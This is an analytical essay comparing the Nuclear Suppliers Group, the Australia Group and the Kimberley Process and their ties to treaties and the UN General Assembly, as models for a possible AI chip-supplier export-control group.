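After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, a party to the treaty. The NSG began meeting again, and in Warsaw in 1992 its members adopted a dual-use list and made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear supply. They also agreed to notify one another when they refused a dual-use sale and to consult before approving a sale that another member had refused.

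| | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| First met | 1971 | 1975 |
| Members in 2026 | 39 | 48 |
| Rules published as | INFCIRC/209 | INFCIRC/254 |
| Covers | Nuclear material and equipment | The same, plus technology and dual-use goods |
| Safeguards for buyers outside the treaty | On material supplied or produced with the import | On all nuclear activities (since 1992, with an exception for India) |

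A committee of the 1990 Review Conference had recommended the full-scope condition, and the parties to the treaty endorsed it in 1995. Stewart gives less weight to the treaty's influence on the group than to the discovery in Iraq and France's decision to join the treaty, which it did in August 1992. Several suppliers had wanted the condition from the start, so the change in French policy probably mattered more than the committee's recommendation.

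### One reactor sale

Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell a power reactor to Kenya, which is a party to the treaty. The company applies to its government for an export licence, because reactors and their main parts are on the trigger list. The NSG does not vote on the sale. South Korean officials check that Kenya has full-scope safeguards, effective export controls and adequate protection against theft. They also obtain formal assurances from the Kenyan government that it will not use the reactor for nuclear explosives or pass it on without the same assurances from the next buyer.

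The details vary by supplier. The law firm Pillsbury found that American exporters face four very different sets of regulations, a burden that exporters in the other countries it surveyed do not face.

Kenya's safeguards agreement is with the IAEA, so South Korea needs no inspectors of its own. Kenya gives the agency the reactor's design and keeps accounts of all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare those accounts with the fuel they find at the site and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits.

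If fuel went missing, the inspectors would report it to the IAEA's director general, who would inform the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. The board can call on Kenya to correct the problem, and can also report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The suppliers could act sooner. In 2005 they agreed on a procedure for suspending nuclear exports to a country that breaks its safeguards agreement, though each government decides for itself.

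A chip-supplier group could license exports and suspend them, as nuclear suppliers do, but it would have nobody to carry out inspections in between. The UN's two AI bodies have no inspectors, and an AI agency modelled on the IAEA exists only as a proposal. Chips would also be harder to inspect than nuclear fuel, because inspectors could count the chips in a data centre much as they count fuel but would still need to find out what the chips were computing.

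### The exemption for India

Because India had military facilities outside safeguards, the 1992 condition kept it from buying foreign reactors or fuel under new contracts. In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation, which required an exception to the group's rules. The NSG granted the exception by consensus in September 2008.

India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, and the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for the civilian facilities. India also promised to give inspectors wider access, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the NSG's guidelines. In return, suppliers could sell to the safeguarded civilian facilities. India kept its weapons, and its military facilities remained closed to inspectors.

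The exemption did not break Article III.2, which requires safeguards on the exported goods and the material they produce, but not on everything else the buyer owns. But it departed from the 1995 decision, in which the treaty's parties had said new buyers should accept full-scope safeguards and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. Every government that approved the exemption was a party to the treaty.

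The best argument for the exemption is that it put more of India's reactors under inspection when India was unlikely to give up its nuclear weapons. But India also gained access to nuclear trade that other states had received only after renouncing them. No treaty body had to approve the exemption or had the power to stop it. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) argues that decisions about nuclear trade had been moving from the treaty to the NSG since the group was founded.

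India still wants foreign reactors. *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (Express Tribune, August 2026) reported that the government intends to open its nuclear sector to private and foreign investors.

### Chinese reactors and Indian membership

Pakistan is also outside the treaty and has military facilities closed to inspectors, but the NSG never gave it an exemption. When China joined the group in 2004, it had already built one reactor for Pakistan at Chashma and signed a contract for a second. The full-scope condition allowed suppliers to honour existing contracts. China has since supplied two more reactors at Chashma and two larger ones near Karachi, all under IAEA safeguards. It argued that its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered the additional Chashma reactors, but the United States disputed this.

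The group could not settle the dispute because it decides by consensus, so China could block any finding against itself. The United States was also in a weak position to insist on the full-scope condition after persuading the group to waive it for India. A chip-supplier group would face the same problem if a member claimed that an old contract covered new sales.

India applied to join the NSG in 2016, and Pakistan did so soon afterwards. Members consider several factors when assessing an applicant, including whether it belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the group has refused both countries because they do not belong to the NPT. India is still seeking support, and India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reported Slovakia's backing in June 2026.

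Treaty membership seems to matter to India's application, but its effect is hard to separate from India's rivalry with China. China, the most prominent opponent of the application, cites the treaty and also competes with India for influence in Asia. The group has not always insisted on treaty membership, since France took part for seventeen years before joining the treaty.

### The charge of a cartel

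Under Article IV, all parties have an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". They also have a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Many developing countries saw the 1978 guidelines as an attack on these rights. The UN Secretariat records their complaint that suppliers had gone beyond Article III.2 and written the rules without the buyers.

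In the 1970s, French officials worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear "haves", according to the Wilson Center's documents. The 1977 State Department telegram cites criticism of the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a "secret cartel" among the reasons to publish its guidelines.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, made a similar complaint at the 2026 Review Conference. Its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) objects to "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" that restrict peaceful exports to developing countries. It also accuses some nuclear-weapon states of helping countries outside the treaty to develop nuclear weapons. In a second statement that day, the movement said that any limit on nuclear transfers to a treaty party with comprehensive (full-scope) safeguards was contrary to the treaty. Both statements came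 from the movement's treaty members. India belongs to the movement but has not joined the treaty, so it was not among them.

The suppliers reply most fully in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which points out that the group has no mechanism for limiting supply. It adds that members have refused listed goods to few treaty parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Most members are also major importers and must give the same assurances as any other buyer. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026) argues that the group is needed because Article III.2 leaves out dual-use goods and technology such as reactor designs.

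The two sides disagree most about whether comprehensive safeguards are enough. The Non-Aligned states hold that a buyer that accepts them has earned the right to trade. The suppliers decided in 1994 that an exporter must also be satisfied that a sale will not contribute to proliferation, whatever treaties the buyer has joined. Iraq is strong evidence for the suppliers' view, since it worked secretly on a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities.

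The complaint about who writes the rules is harder to answer, because the NSG acknowledges that non-members had no part in the decisions. Still, "cartel" is a poor description of a group that sets no prices or quotas and whose recent chairs were Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. It would be easier to call a chip-supplier group with half a dozen members a cartel, especially if some of them were also competing with their customers to build better AI.

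### Resolution 1540

The NSG's guidelines apply only to governments that choose to follow them. In 2004, UN Security Council resolution 1540 made export controls mandatory for every state. The Council adopted it soon after the exposure of a network, run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, that had sold centrifuge technology to several countries. The resolution requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, and to control related materials, including their export.

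The NSG's lists were probably the best model for a government that needed export controls, though the Council did not order states to adopt them. The NSG promotes its guidelines as a way to comply. The Council went further in its sanctions on North Korea and banned the supply of everything on the group's lists. This made lists written by 48 governments binding on all UN members, at least for trade with North Korea.

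This would be the most powerful way to connect a chip-supplier group to the UN, and probably the hardest. The General Assembly cannot impose such a duty. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, and the American controls mainly target China. The two governments might agree more easily to keep advanced chips from terrorists or criminals, which would be closer to the original purpose of resolution 1540.

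### Did supplier controls slow proliferation?

Statistical studies have not given a reliable answer, partly because researchers lack good data on what suppliers sold and refused. There are also few cases to compare, since only about ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. The controls grew stricter just as more states joined the treaty and the Cold War ended, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

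SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* finds that goods imported for peaceful purposes played a prominent part in the known cases of proliferation, and calls all these cases failures of export control. The cases show that imports mattered, but they cannot show how often refusing to export goods prevented proliferation, because a government that gives up on a bomb after failing to buy parts rarely announces it.

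Export controls seem to have closed one of Pakistan's routes to a bomb and left another open. French officials, under American pressure, cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant, but Pakistan's government turned to centrifuges and bought uncontrolled goods for them. Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have coordinated dual-use controls earlier if it had kept meeting.

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) attributes past success in curbing proliferation to the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited competition between suppliers, and warns that the conditions for doing so may be eroding. Both superpowers were founding members of the NSG because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable shared interest in limiting who gets AI chips.

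### The four questions

The treaty's parties accepted the duty in Article III.2 but did not appoint anyone to define it. The Zangger Committee took on that task and later won approval, which makes it the closest thing to an implementing body. Governments founded the NSG on their own authority and deliberately included a supplier outside the treaty.

The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) each write their own list by consensus. In 2007 the Committee, which is more closely tied to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than the NSG is, adopted procedures that make it easier to bring its trigger list into line with the NSG's.

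Outsiders can attend NSG seminars and briefings and ask questions. They can declare that they follow the guidelines, but this gives them no rights in the group. They can criticise the suppliers directly at NPT review conferences, but suppliers attend too, and final documents need consensus. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without a final document, as Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports.

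When the treaty's parties and the suppliers have disagreed, the suppliers have followed their own policy. In 1975 the parties urged them by consensus to make safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities a condition of exports to states outside the treaty. The NSG did not adopt that condition until 1992, after France stopped objecting, and in 2008 it exempted India. This largely supports Alter and Meunier's doubt about nesting. The treaty gave the suppliers a shared purpose and a way to defend their rules, but its other parties could not make them keep those rules.

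## The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Australia Group began coordinating export controls on chemicals in 1985, twelve years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, started with a treaty and then worked out what it required of them. Many developing countries thought the chemical convention would make the Australia Group unnecessary, but the group now has 42 member countries plus the EU, and they still control sales to states that have joined the convention.

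Chip suppliers are also acting before there is any universal agreement in their field. The Australia Group's response to the Chemical Weapons Convention gives some idea of what they might do if one is reached later.

### A meeting in Brussels

In early 1984 a UN team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Several governments responded by requiring export licences for such chemicals, but their lists differed, and buyers took advantage of the gaps. NTI's *Australia Group (AG)* records that in April 1985 Australia proposed a joint meeting. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels that June.

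The group has no founding treaty, and its rules do not legally bind its members. Australia permanently supplies the chair and a small secretariat. Members usually meet once a year in Paris and decide by consensus. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, notes that the group is the only one of the four main export control groups without Russia, and that it has agreed changes to its lists more consistently than the others. China is not a member either.

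According to the historian Lee in *The Australia Group at 40*, members drew up their first list of precursors, the chemicals used to make chemical weapons, in 1985. They tightened their controls after it emerged that Western companies had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and extended them to biological weapons in 1991. The five current lists cover precursors; chemical plant equipment, such as corrosion-resistant pumps and valves; biological equipment; human and animal diseases and toxins; and plant diseases.

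Like the nuclear suppliers, Australia Group members consult before selling an item that another member has refused to sell. Its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) limit this "no undercut" policy to "essentially identical" exports. For chemicals, this means the same chemical going to the same recipient. For equipment, similar specifications are enough. After consulting, a member can still approve the sale.

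The policy does not apply to "catch-all" refusals, in which a government blocks the export of an unlisted product because it suspects the buyer of making weapons. It therefore misses new technologies that are not yet on the lists. A chip-supplier group would have the same problem whenever a company released a product just below the control threshold.

### What the convention restricts

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 parties, and the few states outside it include Egypt, Israel and North Korea. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects military sites and civilian chemical plants to check that parties comply.

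Many of the relevant chemicals have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of mustard gas but also a solvent in inks, as Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, explains in its guide. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules, with stricter rules for those that have fewer civilian uses:

| Schedule | Example | Sale to another treaty member | Sale to a state outside the treaty |
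|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no civilian use | Only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with advance notice to the OPCW | No |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | Yes, with yearly totals reported to the OPCW | No, since 2000, apart from some dilute mixtures |
| 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Yes, with yearly totals reported to the OPCW | Yes, if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use |

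These limits give states a reason to join, because a country outside the treaty cannot legally buy Schedule 2 chemicals from any of its 193 members. Article XI also gives members a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and information for peaceful purposes. It bars them from keeping restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention" and would impede peaceful trade, and it requires them to review their national trade rules for consistency with the treaty.

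### One sale under both lists

The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) names 91 precursors and gives a Chemical Weapons Convention schedule for only 40 of them. Manufacturers use potassium fluoride, one of the other 51, to etch glass and make pesticides, but it can also supply the fluorine in sarin.

Suppose a German company wants to sell ten tonnes of potassium fluoride to a pesticide maker in Pakistan. Both countries belong to the convention, but because the chemical is not on any of its schedules, neither government has to report the sale to the OPCW. Germany would have to stop the sale if the buyer wanted the chemical for weapons, but the treaty does not require a licence.

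Germany also belongs to the Australia Group, so the company does need a licence. German officials look at the buyer's record, any middlemen and the stated use. They can refuse if they see a significant risk that someone will divert the chemical, even if the OPCW has no complaint against Pakistan. If the Pakistani company then turned to a South Korean supplier, officials in Seoul would have to consult Berlin before approving the sale, which a government outside the group would not have to do.

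The two sets of rules can also differ for a chemical on both lists. The convention allows a sale of thiodiglycol from Germany to Pakistan without a licence, but Germany requires one as a member of the group.

### Article XI against Article I

Developing states, including Iran and India, argued that controls on fellow treaty members breached Article XI. As in the dispute over nuclear safeguards, they held that a state that gave up the weapons and accepted inspectors had earned the right to trade. They also objected that a small group was judging other members' compliance when the treaty had given that job to the OPCW.

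Iran had reason to resent the controls, since it became one of the countries that most worried the group's members even though Iraq's attacks on Iranians had led to the group's creation. India's objection was partly about status. IDSA (2008), a defence institute in New Delhi, described the group as somewhat secretive, always searching for legitimacy, and reputed to be a club of Western countries.

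The members base their defence on Article I, which forbids a state to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention bans. The NACWC's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law* shows that India has given this wording the force of domestic law. The Australia Group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* presents export licensing as an effective way to carry out this duty. A government can hardly avoid assisting a weapons programme if it does not know what its companies sell.

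The convention's text does not settle the argument. Article XI forbids only restrictions that are "incompatible" with the convention, and the group's members say their controls are compatible because the controls implement Article I. The parties can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice if both sides agree, but no court has ruled on the group's controls.

Syria is the strongest evidence in the suppliers' favour. It joined the convention in 2013 but declared only some of its chemical weapons. The Australia Group (2026) welcomed an OPCW report of 24 May 2026 on a "significant discovery" of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment there. Like Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the Syrian case justifies checking buyers that have joined the treaty, though it does not show that the suppliers usually refuse the right buyers.

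There is less evidence that the controls restrain countries with large chemical industries. Lee argues that the convention and the group both discourage the use of chemical weapons in Russia's war against Ukraine. Yet OPCW reports have confirmed that riot control agents, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare, were used on the battlefield there. Russia has little need to import such chemicals. Supplier controls, including those on chips, work best on buyers that cannot make the product themselves.

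### The promise of August 1992

The dispute nearly spoiled the end of the treaty negotiations. On 6 August 1992, the day before the negotiators were due to finish, the Australian diplomat Paul O'Sullivan read out a statement on behalf of 22 members of the group, which he said was meant to calm concerns about Article XI. The French text appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du désarmement* (1992).

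The 22 states promised to review their controls in light of how the convention was carried out, with the stated aim of lifting them for treaty members that fully met their obligations. O'Sullivan had just described the group as informal consultations held in the absence of any global agreement on export controls. A developing country could reasonably have concluded that the group would wind down once such an agreement existed.

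The Australia Group's members planned to keep the group going. In November 1992 a British MP asked whether countries that signed the convention should remain subject to the group's controls. Douglas Hogg, a foreign office minister, replied that the group would review its work for consistency with the treaty but that Britain would seek to maintain effective controls (Hansard, 1992). In December, a month before the convention opened for signature, the members agreed that the group had a "continuing and important role", as the Australia Group (1993) later reported.

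Two years later, the Australia Group (1994) reaffirmed the August statement and, in the same document, described national licensing as a way to fulfil Article I. Its members evidently saw no contradiction between the two. They had promised only to review the controls "with a view to" lifting them, and had never said who would decide whether a buyer fully complied.

The Australia Group's members made some concessions. In October 2000 they agreed that members could export certain medical and analytical products to parties to the convention without a licence, according to a US regulation reproduced by vLex. The current guidelines also let each government speed up licences for countries with excellent non-proliferation records. But the controls still apply to every destination, including parties to the convention. Developing countries got much less than they had reason to expect, although the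 suppliers could say they had followed the exact wording of their statement.

Chip suppliers might one day offer a similar bargain, such as easier licences for countries that adopt a safety standard agreed in the UN Dialogue. Given the chemical case, buyers would be wise to ask for a date for the easier licences to begin and an independent judge of who meets the standard.

### What the review conferences left open

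Critics could still raise the matter at the review conferences that the convention's members hold about every five years. The first, in 2003, reaffirmed Article XI and the duty to bring national trade rules into line with the convention. It did not say whether the Australia Group's controls met that duty, and neither did the conferences of 2008 and 2013. In 2018 and 2023 the members could not agree on a final document, largely because of disputes over the use of chemical weapons in Syria.

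China then took the broader complaint about export controls to the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority. The Assembly adopted China's resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Brockmann reports that many states saw them as criticism of all the export control groups. Every member of the Australia Group voted against them or abstained. States that cannot get chips could find a majority just as easily for a similar text, though it would also be non-binding.

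### India joins

India joined the Australia Group in January 2018. This was easier than its bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because India had already joined the chemical and biological weapons conventions, as the Australia Group requires, and China had no vote.

India, which has a large chemical industry, also gained a say in rules that its exporters already had to deal with abroad. It probably hoped that a good record in one supplier group would help its application to the other. IDSA's view of the group has since become warmer. Its *Four Decades of the Australia Group* reports that members recognised Indian industry's part in maintaining controls.

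However, India still does not fully defend supplier groups. It abstained on all three of China's resolutions, while most other members voted against the latest one. Joining changed India's position on this group more than its general view of export controls. A chip-supplier group might reduce opposition by admitting a prominent critic, but only if the critic has goods to control, and most of the countries that complain about access to chips do not make them.

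### Overlapping, with some signs of nesting

The group looks nested in the convention in several ways. Its members must be parties to the convention in good standing, its guidelines cite Articles I and XI, and OPCW staff spoke at its 2026 meeting. According to The Trench's *The Australia Group and the prevention of the re-emergence of chemical*, the international lawyer Mónica Chinchilla sees the group's practice as emerging "soft law", meaning rules that states follow without a legal duty to do so.

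But the treaty members did not create the group and cannot change its lists. The seminar slides *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group* (2020) describe the group as operating "independent from" the conventions while supporting their objectives. The two bodies are therefore better described as overlapping. Unlike the Zangger Committee, which started from a paragraph of the nuclear treaty, the Australia Group chose its own task and later found a treaty article to support it.

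Both bodies survived the dispute, mainly because each side would have lost by escalating it. A developing country that left the convention in protest would have lost access to Schedule 2 chemicals and made suppliers more suspicious of it. The suppliers wanted the OPCW's inspections, which they could not carry out in other countries themselves. The vague wording of Article XI let both sides sign the convention without giving up their own interpretations of the article.

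The OPCW and the Australia Group also have fairly separate jobs, since the OPCW verifies what states have and the group's members decide what their companies may sell. After Security Council resolution 1540, many governments outside the group modelled their controls on its lists, which made the lists harder to dismiss as a Western invention. Chip suppliers would be in a weaker position on all these points, because the UN's AI bodies do not carry out inspections and no treaty bans a use of AI that the suppliers could claim their export controls prevent.

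### The four questions

The Australia Group's founding governments authorised it themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention later gave the group's members a duty they could cite, but the parties to the convention never asked the group to carry out that duty.

The group's members write its lists by consensus, sometimes between meetings through a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. The parties to the convention control its three schedules but have no say over the other chemicals on the group's lists.

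Non-members can get briefings, and the group says it contacts about 50 countries a year. A country can also declare that it follows the guidelines, as Kazakhstan did in 2015 and Albania and Montenegro did in 2025. This "adherence" brings information and help but no vote in the group. Kazakhstan still voted for all three of China's resolutions, so it evidently did not regard adherence as a promise to defend the group.

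Australia Group members and other parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention disagreed about Article XI. Both sides could draw legal arguments from the convention, but the members issued the export licences, so they could keep their controls in place despite the other parties' continued objections.

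## The Kimberley Process and the UN General Assembly

The UN General Assembly asked for a diamond trade scheme before governments had designed one, whereas the members of the Australia Group wrote their own rules and later found a treaty article to support them. The resulting Kimberley Process certifies rough (uncut) diamonds to keep rebel armies from profiting from them. The Assembly endorsed the scheme but does not run it. Since the same Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, the case gives a fairly direct idea of how useful its backing would be to a chip-supplier group.

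### How the Assembly came to ask

During the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone sold diamonds to pay for weapons. Many of the stones lay in riverbeds, where people could extract them with shovels and sieves, and a smuggler could carry a fortune in one pocket. Once a dealer had mixed them with other stones, buyers could not tell which ones had come from the rebels.

From 1998, the Security Council allowed states to import Angolan diamonds only with a certificate from the Angolan government, and it later restricted diamonds from Sierra Leone and Liberia too. The Council of the European Union concluded in *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) that these sanctions had neither stopped the trade nor ended the wars. An embargo on one country's diamonds does little if smugglers can take them to a neighbouring country and sell them as local stones.

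In May 2000 southern African producers met diamond companies and campaign groups in Kimberley, a South African mining town. The producers had a commercial motive, because a consumer boycott would have hurt peaceful exporters such as Botswana as well as the rebels. Botswana later told the Assembly that the talks were a matter of life and death for southern Africa, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges Finalization of International Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds* (2002).

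The Assembly adopted resolution 55/56 without a vote on 1 December 2000. It called for a "simple and workable" certification scheme based mainly on national schemes, with agreed minimum standards, compliance arrangements that respected states' sovereignty, and the widest possible participation (UN General Assembly, *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict*, 2001). It told the negotiators to work closely with industry, take account of civil society and report back by the next session.

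The Assembly left the details to the negotiators. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, treats the resolution as the scheme's mandate but calls it deliberately vague, since it did not even prescribe a common certificate. Governments adopted the scheme in Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, and it began on 1 January 2003. The Assembly then encouraged every UN member to take part, according to UN News' *General Assembly welcomes certification plan to stem trade in conflict diamonds*.

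The Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI contains no request of this kind. If governments wanted to make one for chips, resolution 55/56 would be a usable model. It is three pages long and mostly specifies who should negotiate and about what.

### One parcel of diamonds

A parcel on its way from Sierra Leone to Antwerp goes through five steps:

1. The exporter takes the stones to a government office and declares that they are not conflict diamonds.
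2. Officials seal the stones in a tamper-resistant container and issue a numbered certificate that gives the exporter, the importer, the weight and the value. If all the stones come from one country, the certificate names it.
3. The office emails the details to its counterpart in Belgium.
4. Belgian officials check the seals and the certificate. They may open every container or select some according to risk. If everything matches, they confirm the import within ten working days, and if not, they detain the shipment.
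5. The Belgian office tells Sierra Leone that the parcel has arrived.

Participants also agree not to trade rough diamonds with any country outside the scheme. This gives exporters a powerful reason to join. The negotiators represented practically all international trade in rough diamonds, so a country that stayed out would have had almost no legal buyers.

The Kimberley Process is not a treaty. Its core document of 2002 sets out what participants "should" do, and each government makes the rules binding through its own law. The document opens the scheme to any applicant "willing and able" to meet the requirements. Participants also included Taiwan, under the name Chinese Taipei, by recognising that its diamond trade met the requirements, but they did not make it a participant.

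The first step is the weakest. A certificate shows that a government vouched for the stones, but officials often have to take the exporter's word for where they came from. Diamonds smuggled in from a neighbouring country can therefore leave with a genuine certificate. The Kimberley Process has also warned traders about fake certificates from the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Statistics are one check on this. Governments publish trade figures every quarter and production figures twice a year, so others can notice when a country exports far more than it mines. In 2004 participants removed the Republic of the Congo for that reason, and readmitted it three years later.

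Peer review is another check. Participants file yearly reports and receive visits from teams drawn from governments, industry and civil society, according to the World Diamond Council's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*. Under the core document, a country must consent to both the review mission and its members. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) reported that in 2026 the working group on monitoring finished six visit reports and participants submitted 54 annual reports.

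The chair also reports to the General Assembly each year, and the Assembly passes a resolution on the scheme. In 2000 and 2002 the Assembly acted without a vote, but in March 2025 the resolution passed by an "overwhelming majority", according to DMCC's *Kimberley Process Chair Updates UN General Assembly on UAE's Landmark 'Year of Delivery'*.

### The trade waiver

The ban on trade with countries outside the scheme created a legal problem. Under GATT, a WTO member must give all other members its best terms of trade, may not ban imports or exports outright, and must apply any restriction evenly. Refusing diamonds from another WTO member because that member had not joined the scheme could break all three rules.

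GATT has exceptions, including one for action a state takes to meet its peace and security obligations under the UN Charter. But the Assembly had only recommended the scheme, so it was doubtful that states were obliged to follow it. The EU and Switzerland thought the bans were already legal. Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone preferred to be safe and asked for a waiver, which is permission to set aside a trade rule.

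The WTO granted the waiver in May 2003 and backdated it to January. It covers only bans on trade with countries outside the scheme, because members thought the certificate rules among participants were legal without a waiver. A WTO member that loses trade can still demand consultations or bring a dispute. The first waiver ran to the end of 2006, and governments have had to keep renewing it. Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) lists another request for an extension on the WTO's agenda that December.

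The United States took the legal risk seriously. Its diamond law applies only while a WTO waiver or a binding Security Council decision is in force, so a General Assembly resolution would not be enough. President George W. Bush explained this condition in a letter printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003).

A chip-supplier group endorsed by the Assembly would therefore still need a defence at the WTO if it refused to sell to outsiders. WTO members normally grant waivers by consensus, so China could block one. The suppliers would probably cite national security instead, as the United States did when China complained about US chip controls.

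### Buyers inside the scheme

The Kimberley Process includes both buyers and sellers of rough diamonds, whereas in the nuclear and chemical groups, suppliers make rules that outside buyers have to accept. India, a major buyer, chaired the scheme in 2026. It cuts more than 90% of the world's diamonds and imported about 106 million carats of rough stones in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026).

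Industry and civil society are observers. They can take part in discussions and inspections, but only governments count towards a consensus. The KP Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) describes the observers' role in the working groups and review teams.

This makes it hard to call the scheme a cartel. It also worked because the people it was meant to shut out were rebels, who had no seat in it. Exporters and importers both stood to gain from keeping rebel diamonds off the market. US chip controls are meant to restrict states, which would expect a seat in any scheme the Assembly asked for.

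### What the scheme achieved

Participation has grown a little, from 54 participants representing 81 countries in 2014 to 60 representing 86 in 2026, with the EU counted as one participant. *The Lion That Didn't Roar*, a book on the governance of conflict diamonds, acknowledges that the published statistics also made a very secretive trade more transparent.

The same book cites the scheme's estimate that conflict diamonds make up less than 1% of the rough diamond trade. This figure is uncertain because smuggling goes unrecorded and the share depends on what counts as a conflict diamond. In November 2024 participants lifted their last embargo, on the Central African Republic, after 11 years. JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic* points out that the scheme then designated no diamonds as "conflict", although the International Crisis Group had reported a month earlier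 that rebels were still fighting in many rural areas of the country.

The scheme's effect on war is even harder to measure. In its 2013 report to the UN General Assembly, the scheme claimed most of the credit for a "dramatic improvement" in security in several producing countries. But the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the first certificate was issued. The scheme may have helped to keep them from restarting by moving diamonds into legal trade, where governments could tax them. Peacekeepers, embargoes and military defeats also contributed to the improvement, so the scheme's own report is weak evidence of its effect.

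There is more agreement about smuggling. *Paddles for Kimberley*, a critique that proposes reforms, calls it widespread and finds controls extremely weak in many countries, especially those most affected by war.

### Marange

The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that "rebel movements or their allies" use to finance wars against legitimate governments. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army took over the Marange diamond fields from thousands of informal miners. Human rights groups estimated that soldiers killed about 200 people. Because the soldiers worked for the government, Marange's diamonds did not meet the definition.

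Participants could still object to smuggling and poor controls at Marange, and in 2009 they halted its exports. They argued for two years over when sales could resume, and agreed in November 2011 to allow them. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped expose the trade in conflict diamonds, left the scheme the following month.

*Paddles for Kimberley* calls the handling of Zimbabwe "severely flawed" and blames the consensus rule, which lets a few participants block any solution. The definition of conflict diamonds was at least as much to blame, because even with majority voting, participants would have had to treat a massacre as a paperwork problem.

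### Russian diamonds

Russia mines about a third of the world's diamonds, according to EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025). After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine and several Western governments wanted the Kimberley Process to discuss how diamond sales were helping to pay for the war. Russia, which is a participant, refused. The UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024) accuses Russia of abusing the consensus rule to prevent even a discussion.

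The EU and the other G7 countries then acted outside the scheme by banning Russian diamonds, and the EU planned its own system for tracing stones, as EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2024) explains. They still used the scheme's paperwork. From March 2025, the EU required Kimberley certificates to name the exact countries where the stones had been mined, according to Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs*. A smaller group could therefore use the wider scheme's tools for a sanction that the scheme itself could not agree on.

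Participants other than Russia have also obstructed reform. In 2025 an association of 15 African producer countries proposed a broader definition of conflict diamonds, which the World Diamond Council said had wide support. *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (Parker, 2025) reported the council's complaint that a small number of participants had blocked it after three years of work. Civil society groups said the vetoes came from all sides.

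In New Delhi on 4 December 2026, participants again failed to agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds. Ronnie VanderLinden, the council's president, had asked for "a decision on two words". According to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*, civil society groups said participants could not agree even to acknowledge concerns about Russian diamonds and the war.

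### A certificate for bad trade?

Critics argue that the scheme now makes bad diamonds respectable. A shopper told that a stone is "conflict-free" will probably assume that nobody was killed for it, but the certificate means only that no rebel army sold it. *Paddles for Kimberley* concludes that the scheme cannot give consumers the guarantee they care about. Without a certificate, jewellers might have to ask harder questions.

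Supporters reply that the scheme has kept rebels from selling diamonds openly and has not ruined countries that depend on mining. IANS's *World's largest importer of uncut diamonds, India at UN projects way to curb illegal exploitation* (2026) reported that India's UN ambassador, P. Harish, made this case in November 2026. Harish also warned that stricter standards could become disguised trade barriers against developing countries. His concern is fair, since a family digging in a riverbed can handle much less paperwork than a mining company.

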